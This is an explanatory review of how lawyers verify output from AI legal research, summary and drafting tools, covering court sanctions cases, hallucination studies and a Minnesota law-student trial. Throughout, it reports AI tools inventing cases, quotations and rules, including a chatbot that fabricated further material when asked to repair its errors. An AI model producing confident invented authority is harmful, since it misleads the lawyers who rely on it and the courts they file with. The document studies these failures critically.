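# Measuring and promoting critical thinking when lawyers rely on AI legal decision-support systems

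## Legal AI tools and what it means to think critically about them

A legal decision-support system is software that gives a lawyer or judge an answer, a draft, a summary, a prediction or a score, but leaves the decision to them. Such software is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. In late 2022, public chatbots arrived that were built on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words come next. Lawyers now use these models to find cases, summarize testimony and draft arguments, and they remain responsible for whatever they sign.

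For a lawyer using an AI tool, critical thinking means examining the reasons and evidence for an output, considering alternatives, and deciding on that basis whether to accept it. How lawyers do this depends a good deal on the tool, because some tools show their sources and others show only a number.

### What goes in and what comes out

Research assistants such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Lexis+ AI answer questions asked in ordinary language. They search the vendor's database of cases and statutes and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search may miss the passage that matters, or the model may misread a passage that the search found. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the second kind of failure. The defender said that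 an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity may state a rule and cite a real case that does not contain it.

General chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot) can answer the same question without consulting a legal database. The model may compose a citation from patterns in its training text, and the citation can look right even if the case does not exist. This is called a hallucination, which is content that an AI system presents as fact though it is invented or unsupported by its source. In a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, one federal judge recalled a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write the same memo. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

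With summary and contract-review tools, the lawyer supplies the source document. A summary tool condenses a deposition transcript into a few pages. A contract-review tool takes a contract and a list of points to check, then flags clauses or answers each point. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, describes ContractNLI, a research dataset in which the task is to decide whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The lawyer has everything needed to check the output, but a full check means reading the document that the tool was supposed to save the lawyer from reading. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent in such summaries and concentrates on showing the reviewer what a summary left out or asserted without support.

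Risk scores for judges estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. A statistical formula calculates the score from facts about the defendant, typically age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The judge has no citation to look up, so has to ask what the formula leaves out and whether this defendant differs from the people whose records the estimate is based on.

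### One question, one flawed answer

An example makes the basic terms easier to distinguish. Suppose a creditor objects to a debtor's discharge (the court order that releases a bankrupt person from debts) after the deadline in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The debtor loses on the merits and only then argues that the objection was late. The debtor's lawyer asks a research tool whether the debtor can still rely on the deadline.

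The tool answers yes, the deadline is jurisdictional, meaning that it limits the court's power and no party can waive it. The tool cites two cases. *Taylor v. Freeland & Kronz* is a real 1992 US Supreme Court decision, and the tool correctly reports its holding that a trustee who missed a thirty-day bankruptcy deadline could not contest the debtor's claimed exemption afterwards. *In re Vellacourt*, which supposedly let a debtor raise a missed deadline after judgment, does not exist. The answer also omits *Kontrick v. Ryan*, the 2004 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the deadline in question is not jurisdictional and that a debtor who raises it too late forfeits the right to rely on it. That holding defeats the client's argument, but nothing on the screen indicates this.

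The scenario is fictional, but a real legal AI tool has made a similar mistake. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes a test of 2024 products in which Westlaw's assistant produced an answer saying that a paragraph in the bankruptcy rules makes deadlines jurisdictional. That paragraph does not exist, and *Kontrick* supports the opposite conclusion.

Reliance means acting on a system's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a lawyer may distrust a tool and still paste its answer into a brief. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) takes this distinction from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Because one answer can be correct in one part and wrong in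 another, a lawyer may have to decide separately whether to accept each part.

| Part of the answer | The lawyer accepts it | The lawyer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor*, real and correctly reported | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| *Vellacourt*, invented | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| The conclusion, wrong in light of the missing *Kontrick* | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

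Under-reliance is easy to overlook here. A lawyer who discovers that *Vellacourt* is fake and rejects the whole answer avoids one error but makes another, because *Taylor* was sound and may be useful elsewhere in the case.

*Vellacourt* is an error of commission, a false statement in the output, while the absence of *Kontrick* is an error of omission. The difference matters for verification, which means checking an output against a source independent of the system that produced it. Searching a case database for *Vellacourt* takes a minute and shows that the case was invented. A search for *Taylor* confirms that it exists. Neither search necessarily leads to *Kontrick*. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to perform. That is slightly too strong, since a lawyer might find the missing case without redoing all of that work by looking up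 which later decisions cite *Taylor* or running one independent search on the rule, though both steps go beyond reviewing the text on the screen.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A lawyer would show this bias if she half remembered from a seminar that parties can forfeit bankruptcy deadlines, but dismissed the memory because an AI tool's contrary answer was fluent and included citations. If she never knew the rule and accepted the answer because she was in a hurry, she would still be over-relying on the tool, but automation bias would not be the reason.

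Confirming that every cited case exists is therefore a small part of critical thinking. *Taylor* exists, but it does not support the conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings.

### Who uses the tools

Surveys of lawyers' AI use differ in whom they ask and what they count as use. Williams cites one in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. The later figure counts organisations and may cover other professions, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier two. Adoption looks faster in legal aid. Nine in ten legal aid staff surveyed in Illinois in 2024 used AI rarely or never, and a different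 survey a year later found 74% using it. Court filings provide evidence that does not depend on self-report. Williams notes that in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, though detectors make mistakes.

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, drawn from a population of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Of the respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, at 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

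The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. On a later question, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had earlier reported using one of the listed AI tools. The researchers suggest that these judges made an oversight or used AI so rarely that they did not think of it. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error. Nearly four in five of the judges did not respond to the survey, and only six appeals judges did. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

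Thirty percent of the judges surveyed used AI for legal research, and 15.5% used it to review documents. Two of the 110 judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and two used it to "make decisions". None of the twelve tools listed in the survey was a risk score, so the survey has no adoption figure for risk scores.

### How often the tools err

The most quoted error rate for commercial legal AI products is now out of date. In spring 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal queries to three AI research assistants and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the responses. They counted any incorrect information, and any false claim that a source supports a proposition, as a hallucination. According to LLRX, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's assistant 42%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis disputed the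 findings, and both have since released newer products.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent independent test, but it measures something else. It gave the fifty-state survey tools of Westlaw and Lexis yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law, drawn from a benchmark of 1,647, and scored the answers against tables compiled by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the official tables, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer would mostly face errors of commission with Westlaw's tool and errors of omission, which are harder to see, with Lexis+ AI.

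These scores warrant caution. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the testers had to cut the context they gave it. Some of the testers had also built a rival research tool, STARA, which scored 83%, and they rechecked the answer key in full only for STARA's apparent errors. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were correct, because the government attorneys had missed the provisions. A lawyer who trusted the official tables over STARA would have rejected those 135 correct results. The correction raised STARA's score to 92%. It would probably help Westlaw less, since on three questions the team examined closely, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct.

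Comparing the 2024 and 2026 results cannot show whether commercial products have improved, because one team graded open-ended research answers and the other scored yes-or-no questions in a single field of law.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tracked citation errors in general chatbots over time by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 resulting case citations. Early models invented or mismatched about a quarter of them. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model, a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are lower bounds because the study counted a citation as hallucinated only if no such case existed or the name did not match the reference, so a real case cited for something it never held passed as correct. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*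 (2026) repeats much higher figures from a 2024 study, 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, but those come from direct questions about federal cases and from models long since replaced.

Demir tested what models do when the right authority is not among the candidates, as with *Kontrick*. The test used 5,314 multiple-choice items in which a model must pick the holding (the ruling on a point of law) for which a court cited a case. Every item included the option "none of these", and in 1,670 items Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Most were small, cheap models running with little reasoning, and none was a legal product, so the percentages do not carry over to Westlaw or Lexis. The pattern still matters because a hurried reader is likely to find the nearest available case plausible.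 Another type of model, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text, was more cautious and chose wrongly in 30% of the altered items. However, it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items that contained the right holding, an error similar to a person's under-reliance on correct advice.

A public tracker that Demir cites in October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many flawed ones went unnoticed.

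Williams argues that a lawyer deciding how much to check needs to know how often a tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies of legal tools address the first, but only for particular products at particular times. The third depends on the reviewer as much as on the software, and the finished document is poor evidence of what the reviewer did. Two lawyers could receive the flawed bankruptcy answer and file identical briefs, each citing *Taylor* and dropping *Vellacourt*. One looked up both cases, read them and considered whether later decisions had changed the rule, while the other cut the second citation to save space. Their reliance on the two citations was equally appropriate, but only the first lawyer thought critically. A third lawyer might reason carefully, search independently and still miss *Kontrick*. Courts can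 require a signature certifying that a review took place, but the signature does not record what the reviewer did. A project at Tel Aviv University has taken up this problem.

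## How checking fails between the AI's answer and the lawyer's signature

Court orders contain the most detailed public accounts of what lawyers do between receiving an AI answer and signing a filing, because judges can question lawyers under oath. These accounts are a skewed sample, since judges write them only when a filing has gone wrong. The lawyers are also describing their own conduct and hope to avoid punishment.

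A lawyer typically prompts a tool, reads the draft, perhaps looks up some of the authorities, makes changes, and then signs the document or passes it to a colleague to sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that this requires, at a minimum, reading the authorities cited.

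### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for a co-defendant, noticed and emailed him a list of errors. Feldman replied by asking MacMull to "run" a corrected brief, which MacMull took as a request to check Feldman's citations. MacMull refused and told the court.

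In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla set out what Feldman then said under oath. He had given up a research subscription because of its cost. A bar association library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but he "didn't have the time" to go there. He found cases through Google and vLex, a cheaper research service with some AI features. He then used three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a cite checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again".

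Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him, and found that AI had generated the fake citations and that he had failed to verify them. The only evidence for the three rounds of checks is Feldman's account, which she called incoherent, so we can learn little from them about how well vLex or Paxton AI detect invented cases. By either account, nobody opened the cited cases before the brief reached the court.

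Feldman's later filings are more instructive, because by then he knew the judge was examining every citation. For a proposed reply brief, he listed his cases in a spreadsheet and, he said, confirmed each citation without reviewing the substance. The brief still cited a nonexistent *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He meant a New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. To defend the citation, he produced a Google Scholar search whose third result was another *Himmelstein*, but that case had a different citation, came from a federal court in Washington and concerned credit reporting. He had searched for something that resembled his citation, which is a much weaker test than looking up the citation and reading what is there.

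Affable lost the case because Failla entered default judgment over what its lawyer had filed. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the fake cases, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The firm's summary says she found bad faith because Feldman knew his method would very probably produce fake cases and used it anyway, whether or not he knew that the ones he cited were fake.

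### Why a wrong draft looks finished

A legal citation has a fixed format of party names, volume, page, court and year. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks AI errors in court, told the news agency AFP that this makes fake citations easy for a model to generate. He added that since no lawyer knows every past case, the only way to spot a fake is to look it up. Before language models, a brief with thirty neat citations was fair evidence that somebody had done hours of research. A chatbot can now produce citations that look the same in seconds, and experienced readers may still treat the format as a sign of that work.

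Evidence on this effect comes mostly from people without legal training. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority verified the advice, for example by comparing several models. Most posts did not mention verification, and the study concludes that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. However, a post that doesn't mention checking is weak evidence that the person didn't check. The findings may also not apply to lawyers, who know they are supposed to check.

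Readers can also keep relying on the AI's first answer after its support has been removed. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, fake citations were removed from a filing but the statements of law they had supported stayed in. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup. A court order cannot establish whether the edit was a coverup or a result of anchoring, but an honest lawyer could make the same edit. Once a draft asserts a rule, a lawyer may be tempted to look for a replacement citation when it would be better to check whether the rule is true.

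Lawyers most readily cite time pressure to explain why they skipped checks. In May 2026 Jason Greaves told a California judge that he had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained invented quotations. Deadlines plausibly cause skipped checks, but they are also a convenient excuse. Lawyers who did check under the same deadlines don't have to explain themselves to a judge, so explanations given in court can't establish how much deadlines matter.

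### Repairs, co-signers and a second AI

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana personal injury case, the plaintiff's lawyer, a Mr. Wilkins, had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, according to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The clerk found fabricated quotations, but Wilkins asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited or that misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, The Straits Times reported.

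Wilkins filed a different version of the document from the one the clerk had reviewed. Whenever a lawyer asks a model to rewrite a passage, the whole passage needs to be checked again, including sentences that were sound before. The clerk's discovery should also have made Wilkins more suspicious of the rest of the draft, but he only set out to fix what the clerk had found.

Both Feldman and Wilkins relied on AI to check AI. Whether that counts as verification depends on what the second system consults. A language model asked to confirm a citation without access to a case database may draw on the same patterns that made the citation look right. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that hallucination in legal work is a foreseeable result of how these models generate text, not a random glitch. If so, two similar models are likely to fail on some of the same questions.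 Software that looks up each citation in a collection of real cases provides an independent check that the case exists. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs such a service with more than 18 million citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the service cannot tell whether a case supports the point for which a brief cites it.

Having more people review a filing does not necessarily catch its errors either. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the US bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised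 to the judge, acknowledged AI hallucinations and said the firm had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* noted that the firm's ordinary review process had also missed the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reported that the firm later reviewed all its filings in the matter again and found no other errors that it attributed to AI.

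Sullivan & Cromwell, a wealthy firm, had a policy for AI use and a separate review, and both failed on the same document. Such safeguards can weaken each other. A reviewer who knows that the firm has an AI protocol may assume that the drafter followed it, and a drafter who expects a review may take less care. This may have happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, but that is a guess. In a 2026 Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides over AI-assisted briefs and explicitly warned against acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel, the lawyer near the court who joins a case alongside colleagues from elsewhere.

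Judges can make the same mistake with their staff. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used generative AI on a draft restraining order, and the court issued it with a nonexistent appellate decision, invented legislative text and declarations from fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, took the case away from the judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

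### Counting the failures that courts catch

Charlotin began collecting these decisions in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 his database held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Under his rules, a case is normally included only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track fake citations more broadly.

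Several things have to happen before a bad filing becomes an entry, and the total is roughly a product:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with hallucinated material × chance that someone notices × chance that the court addresses it in writing × chance that Charlotin learns of the decision

The database shows how many filings containing hallucinations were recorded, but not what fraction of all such filings they represent. Suppose 400 entries came from the filings of one quarter. If half of that quarter's filings containing hallucinations reached the database, there were 800 in total, but if one in fifty did, there were 20,000. Both fractions are assumptions, and the database contains no evidence for choosing between them.

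Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* nevertheless compares just over 955 known US cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that this counts only the errors somebody caught. The denominator is also a problem because it includes every case in which nobody used AI.

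The recent trend is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. He may be right, but the count could also fall if fewer people noticed the errors or if judges tired of writing about them. Decisions also lag behind filings (by eight months in *Flycatcher*), and the newest quarters are probably the least complete because cases are added as people find them.

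When Vaquill counted the database's US entries on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyer entries rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name a tool. ChatGPT is the most common, with about 57, and between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can rank the tools by risk from these counts without knowing how many lawyers used each one and how much.

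### Does checking use up the time saved?

If lawyers know that they must read the cases, it is fair to ask why they skip it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, offers an economic answer. As AI makes legal work faster, he argues, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In simple terms:

time saved = time by hand − (time to prompt and edit + time to verify)

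The argument rests on the premises that AI output has no reliable connection to the truth, that its workings are too opaque for a lawyer to know which parts to trust, and that duties of honesty to the court oblige the lawyer to check manually. These premises are plausible, but they establish only that verification is necessary. AI's value disappears only if verification also takes about as long as the work the AI replaces. University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) makes clear that Yuvaraj presents this link as a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that the paper has no new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI only for particular parts of a file.

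The following figures, in minutes, are assumed, but they illustrate how much depends on the task.

| Task | By hand | Prompt and edit | Verify | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a case that supports a known rule | 90 | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Summarise a long deposition | 360 | 10 | 300 | 50 |
| Establish that no contrary authority exists | 180 | 10 | 180 | −10 |

Finding a case takes much longer than reading it, so checking a case the AI found preserves most of the time saved. A careful lawyer would have read the case with or without the AI, so much of this "verification" is not extra work. Fully checking the deposition summary requires reading the deposition, which uses up most of the time saved. In the last row, the lawyer has to repeat the search, so no time is saved and the paradox holds completely.

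Some discussions of the paradox conflate the effort of checking with the importance of the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. That is often true, but a filing deadline is high-stakes, and a lawyer can confirm it in a minute by reading the rule. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's further claim that automated checking does not reduce the effort, because the checker may have the same flaws. That is a reasonable worry about a second chatbot, but it is much less persuasive for a database lookup that establishes whether a case exists, though the lawyer still has to read the case.

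A lawyer who took the paradox as a general rule might under-rely on AI, refusing its help even for the first task in the table and losing correct results that are easy to check. The opposite temptation, to skip checks, is probably stronger in practice, because skipping a check saves time the same day, while any resulting harm appears months later, if anyone notices it.

### Thirty citations

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each is false with probability 2%, independently of the others. Both numbers are assumed. The 2% falls within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for recent chatbots. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one false citation is therefore

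1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

If a review catches 80% of the false citations, each citation has a 0.4% chance of being false and going undetected, and the filed brief has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.996³⁰) of containing at least one. Reducing that to 1% would require a review that catches more than 98% of false citations. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of what the first missed would reduce the 11% to roughly 2%, but a second signatory who assumes the first has checked would not reduce it at all.

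The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If the 2% rate applied evenly to every brief, 14 fakes among 60 citations, as in *Flycatcher*, would be practically impossible. Errors probably cluster, because some tools and some questions produce far more of them than others. In an extreme case with the same average, one brief in ten would have a 20% rate of false citations and the rest would have none. Only about 10% of briefs would then contain a false citation, but those briefs would have six on average. Spot-checking five random citations in one of them would expose at least one fake about two times in three, compared with about one time in ten under the even 2% rate. When one citation turns out to be false, it therefore makes sense to check all the others.

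### Errors that are missing from the page

The 80% in this calculation applies only to false citations, which a reviewer can look up one by one. A reviewer who checks only what is in the draft, however diligently, will miss what it leaves out, such as the *Kontrick* decision in the fictional bankruptcy example.

AI-written briefs can also leave out arguments, not just cases. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client did not need to give up. Every citation in such a brief may be real, and a reviewer has to know the earlier filings to spot a dropped argument. The only safeguard Hicks names for this kind of error is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

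Sanctions data are little help in studying omissions. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict, a seller of legal documents, of 3,609 documented errors. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%, so omissions could account for at most about 1%. This is presumably because opponents and judges complain about what a brief says and have little reason to report a winning argument it left out.

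### When errors become rare

Invented citations may be becoming less common. An analysis reported by Nature, which has not been peer-reviewed, found that the newest language models almost never cite nonexistent academic sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. The finding may not hold for legal citations. A Columbia University researcher also cautioned that fabricated references in published academic papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use the models and not always the latest ones. In court filings, the type of error seems to be changing. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Lawyers will not catch these errors by checking only that the cited case exists.

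More accurate AI can also make reviewers worse at catching its errors, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of these misses disappeared when volunteers could take back a hasty answer, so some of the effect came from pressing the wrong key out of habit.

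Neither experiment involved legal text, and checking citations differs from scanning a screen as the volunteers did. A lawyer who looks up every citation will find out whether each case exists without having to notice anything odd. The research is more relevant to judgements that need attention, such as whether a real case supports a sentence, and to the earlier decision whether to check at all. After opening two hundred sound citations in a row, a lawyer could reasonably argue for skipping the next one.

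Suppose a better tool cuts the false-citation rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the lawyer, reassured by its record, now catches only 20% of the false citations instead of 80%. Each citation still has a 0.4% chance of being false and going uncaught, so the chance that the filed brief contains at least one false citation stays at about 11%. The drop to 20% is an assumption chosen to make the two cases equal, and it is far larger than any drop in the screen experiments. If the catch rate fell only to 60%, that chance would be about 6%, and the better tool would still make the filing safer.

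## What studies show about legal judgement with AI advice

Sanctions orders describe only filings that went wrong, but an experiment can also include people who used AI and did well, and compare them with people who had no AI. The trials of AI-assisted legal writing described below tested law students, while the best evidence on working judges concerns risk scores, which come without supporting arguments. Anyone who wants to know how practising lawyers treat a chatbot's draft has to extrapolate from one or the other.

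### The Minnesota trial

Many people fear that lawyers who let AI do the first reading of a problem will understand it less well when they have to argue it themselves. Four professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested this in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, appeared in April 2026.

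The students played associates at a law firm and did four tasks on one problem about servitudes on personal property (restrictions on an object that bind later owners). The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work from the start with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest language models.

| Task | Time limit | AI-first group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo synthesising the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
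| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the AI-first students were told to upload the sources, ask Gemini to synthesise the rule, read the sources, check Gemini's answer against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. The trial therefore tested AI use combined with verification, and its results may not apply to lawyers who skip the reading. The grades also do not measure how carefully each student checked.

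Gemini improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and the AI-first students also finished sooner. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), reports that early AI use did not reduce comprehension and that the AI-first students wrote better application memos than the comparison group, although neither group had AI for that task. Before the trial, the researchers had registered a prediction that these students would do worse once they lost access to AI.

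The abstract gives the direction of these later effects but not their size. The number of students sets a limit on how precise any estimate could be. With about 50 in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two average scores extends on either side of the estimate by roughly

1.96 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.39 standard deviations.

The finding of "no reduction in comprehension" is weaker than the finding of better application memos, where the researchers reported a difference opposite to the one they expected. Even if the groups had tied exactly on the multiple-choice test, the data would still be compatible with early AI use having lowered comprehension by more than a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average AI-first student at about the 35th percentile of the comparison group. The test also had six questions, which is a coarse measure of whether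 somebody understands an unfamiliar area of law.

### What carried over to the second memo

Schwarcz concludes that the AI-first group wrote better application memos because Gemini had helped them understand the rules when they wrote the first memo. This advantage disappeared when the researchers compared students with similar grades on the first memo.

Another possible explanation is that the AI-first students had better notes when they wrote the second memo. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, reports that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Even a student who understood little could have applied a clear statement of the rule that Gemini had largely written. This would also explain why the advantage disappears among students with similar first memos, since they had similarly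 good notes. On the multiple-choice test, which students took without notes, the researchers report no harm from early AI use but do not claim a benefit.

Another weakness of comparing students with similar first memos is that the students may still differ in ability. A student who earned a high grade without AI is probably more capable than one who earned the same grade with it. A cleaner test would take away the first memo before the second task, or give every student the same one.

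Time pressure may have contributed too. On the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, 2026), a reader objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the materials and write a memo. One of the professors replied that the packet was only 12 pages, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the comparison group used 69.46 minutes on average, which he took as a sign that students had enough time. But an average so close to the limit could equally mean that many of them ran out of time. If so, Gemini's apparent benefit to understanding came partly from easing time pressure. The professor also replied that lawyers often work to tight deadlines. That is true, and a benefit that depends on time pressure would still be worth having, but it would not show that people learn more from reading with AI than without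 it.

### Why good memos got worse in revision

The result least favorable to AI came from the last task, in which everyone used Gemini to revise the application memo. Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper as describing "a modest deterioration" in many cases. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI the Devil?* wrongly attributes this to bringing AI in early, but the decline occurred in the final task, when both groups had AI.

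Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean. A memo's grade reflects both its quality and some luck in the grading. The memos with the highest grades are, on average, good memos that also benefited from luck, so their grades tend to fall when someone grades them again. The lowest grades tend to rise for the same reason.

An example with assumed numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the average grade is 60 and 80% of the variation in grades reflects real quality. The expected quality of a memo graded 80 is then

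60 + 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 76.

If a new grader marked the same memos unchanged, one first graded 80 would appear to lose four points and one first graded 40 would appear to gain four. If Gemini then improved every memo by two points, the strong memo's grade would fall from 80 to 78 and the weak one's would rise from 40 to 46. AI would appear to have harmed the best students, although it helped everyone equally.

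Regression to the mean is probably smaller in the Minnesota trial than it would be between two separate exams. A student who thought of a good argument by luck in the first draft still has it in the revised version, so only grading errors would cause regression. If 95% of the variation in grades reflected real quality, the memo graded 80 would fall by only one point through regression, and Gemini's two-point improvement would more than offset that.

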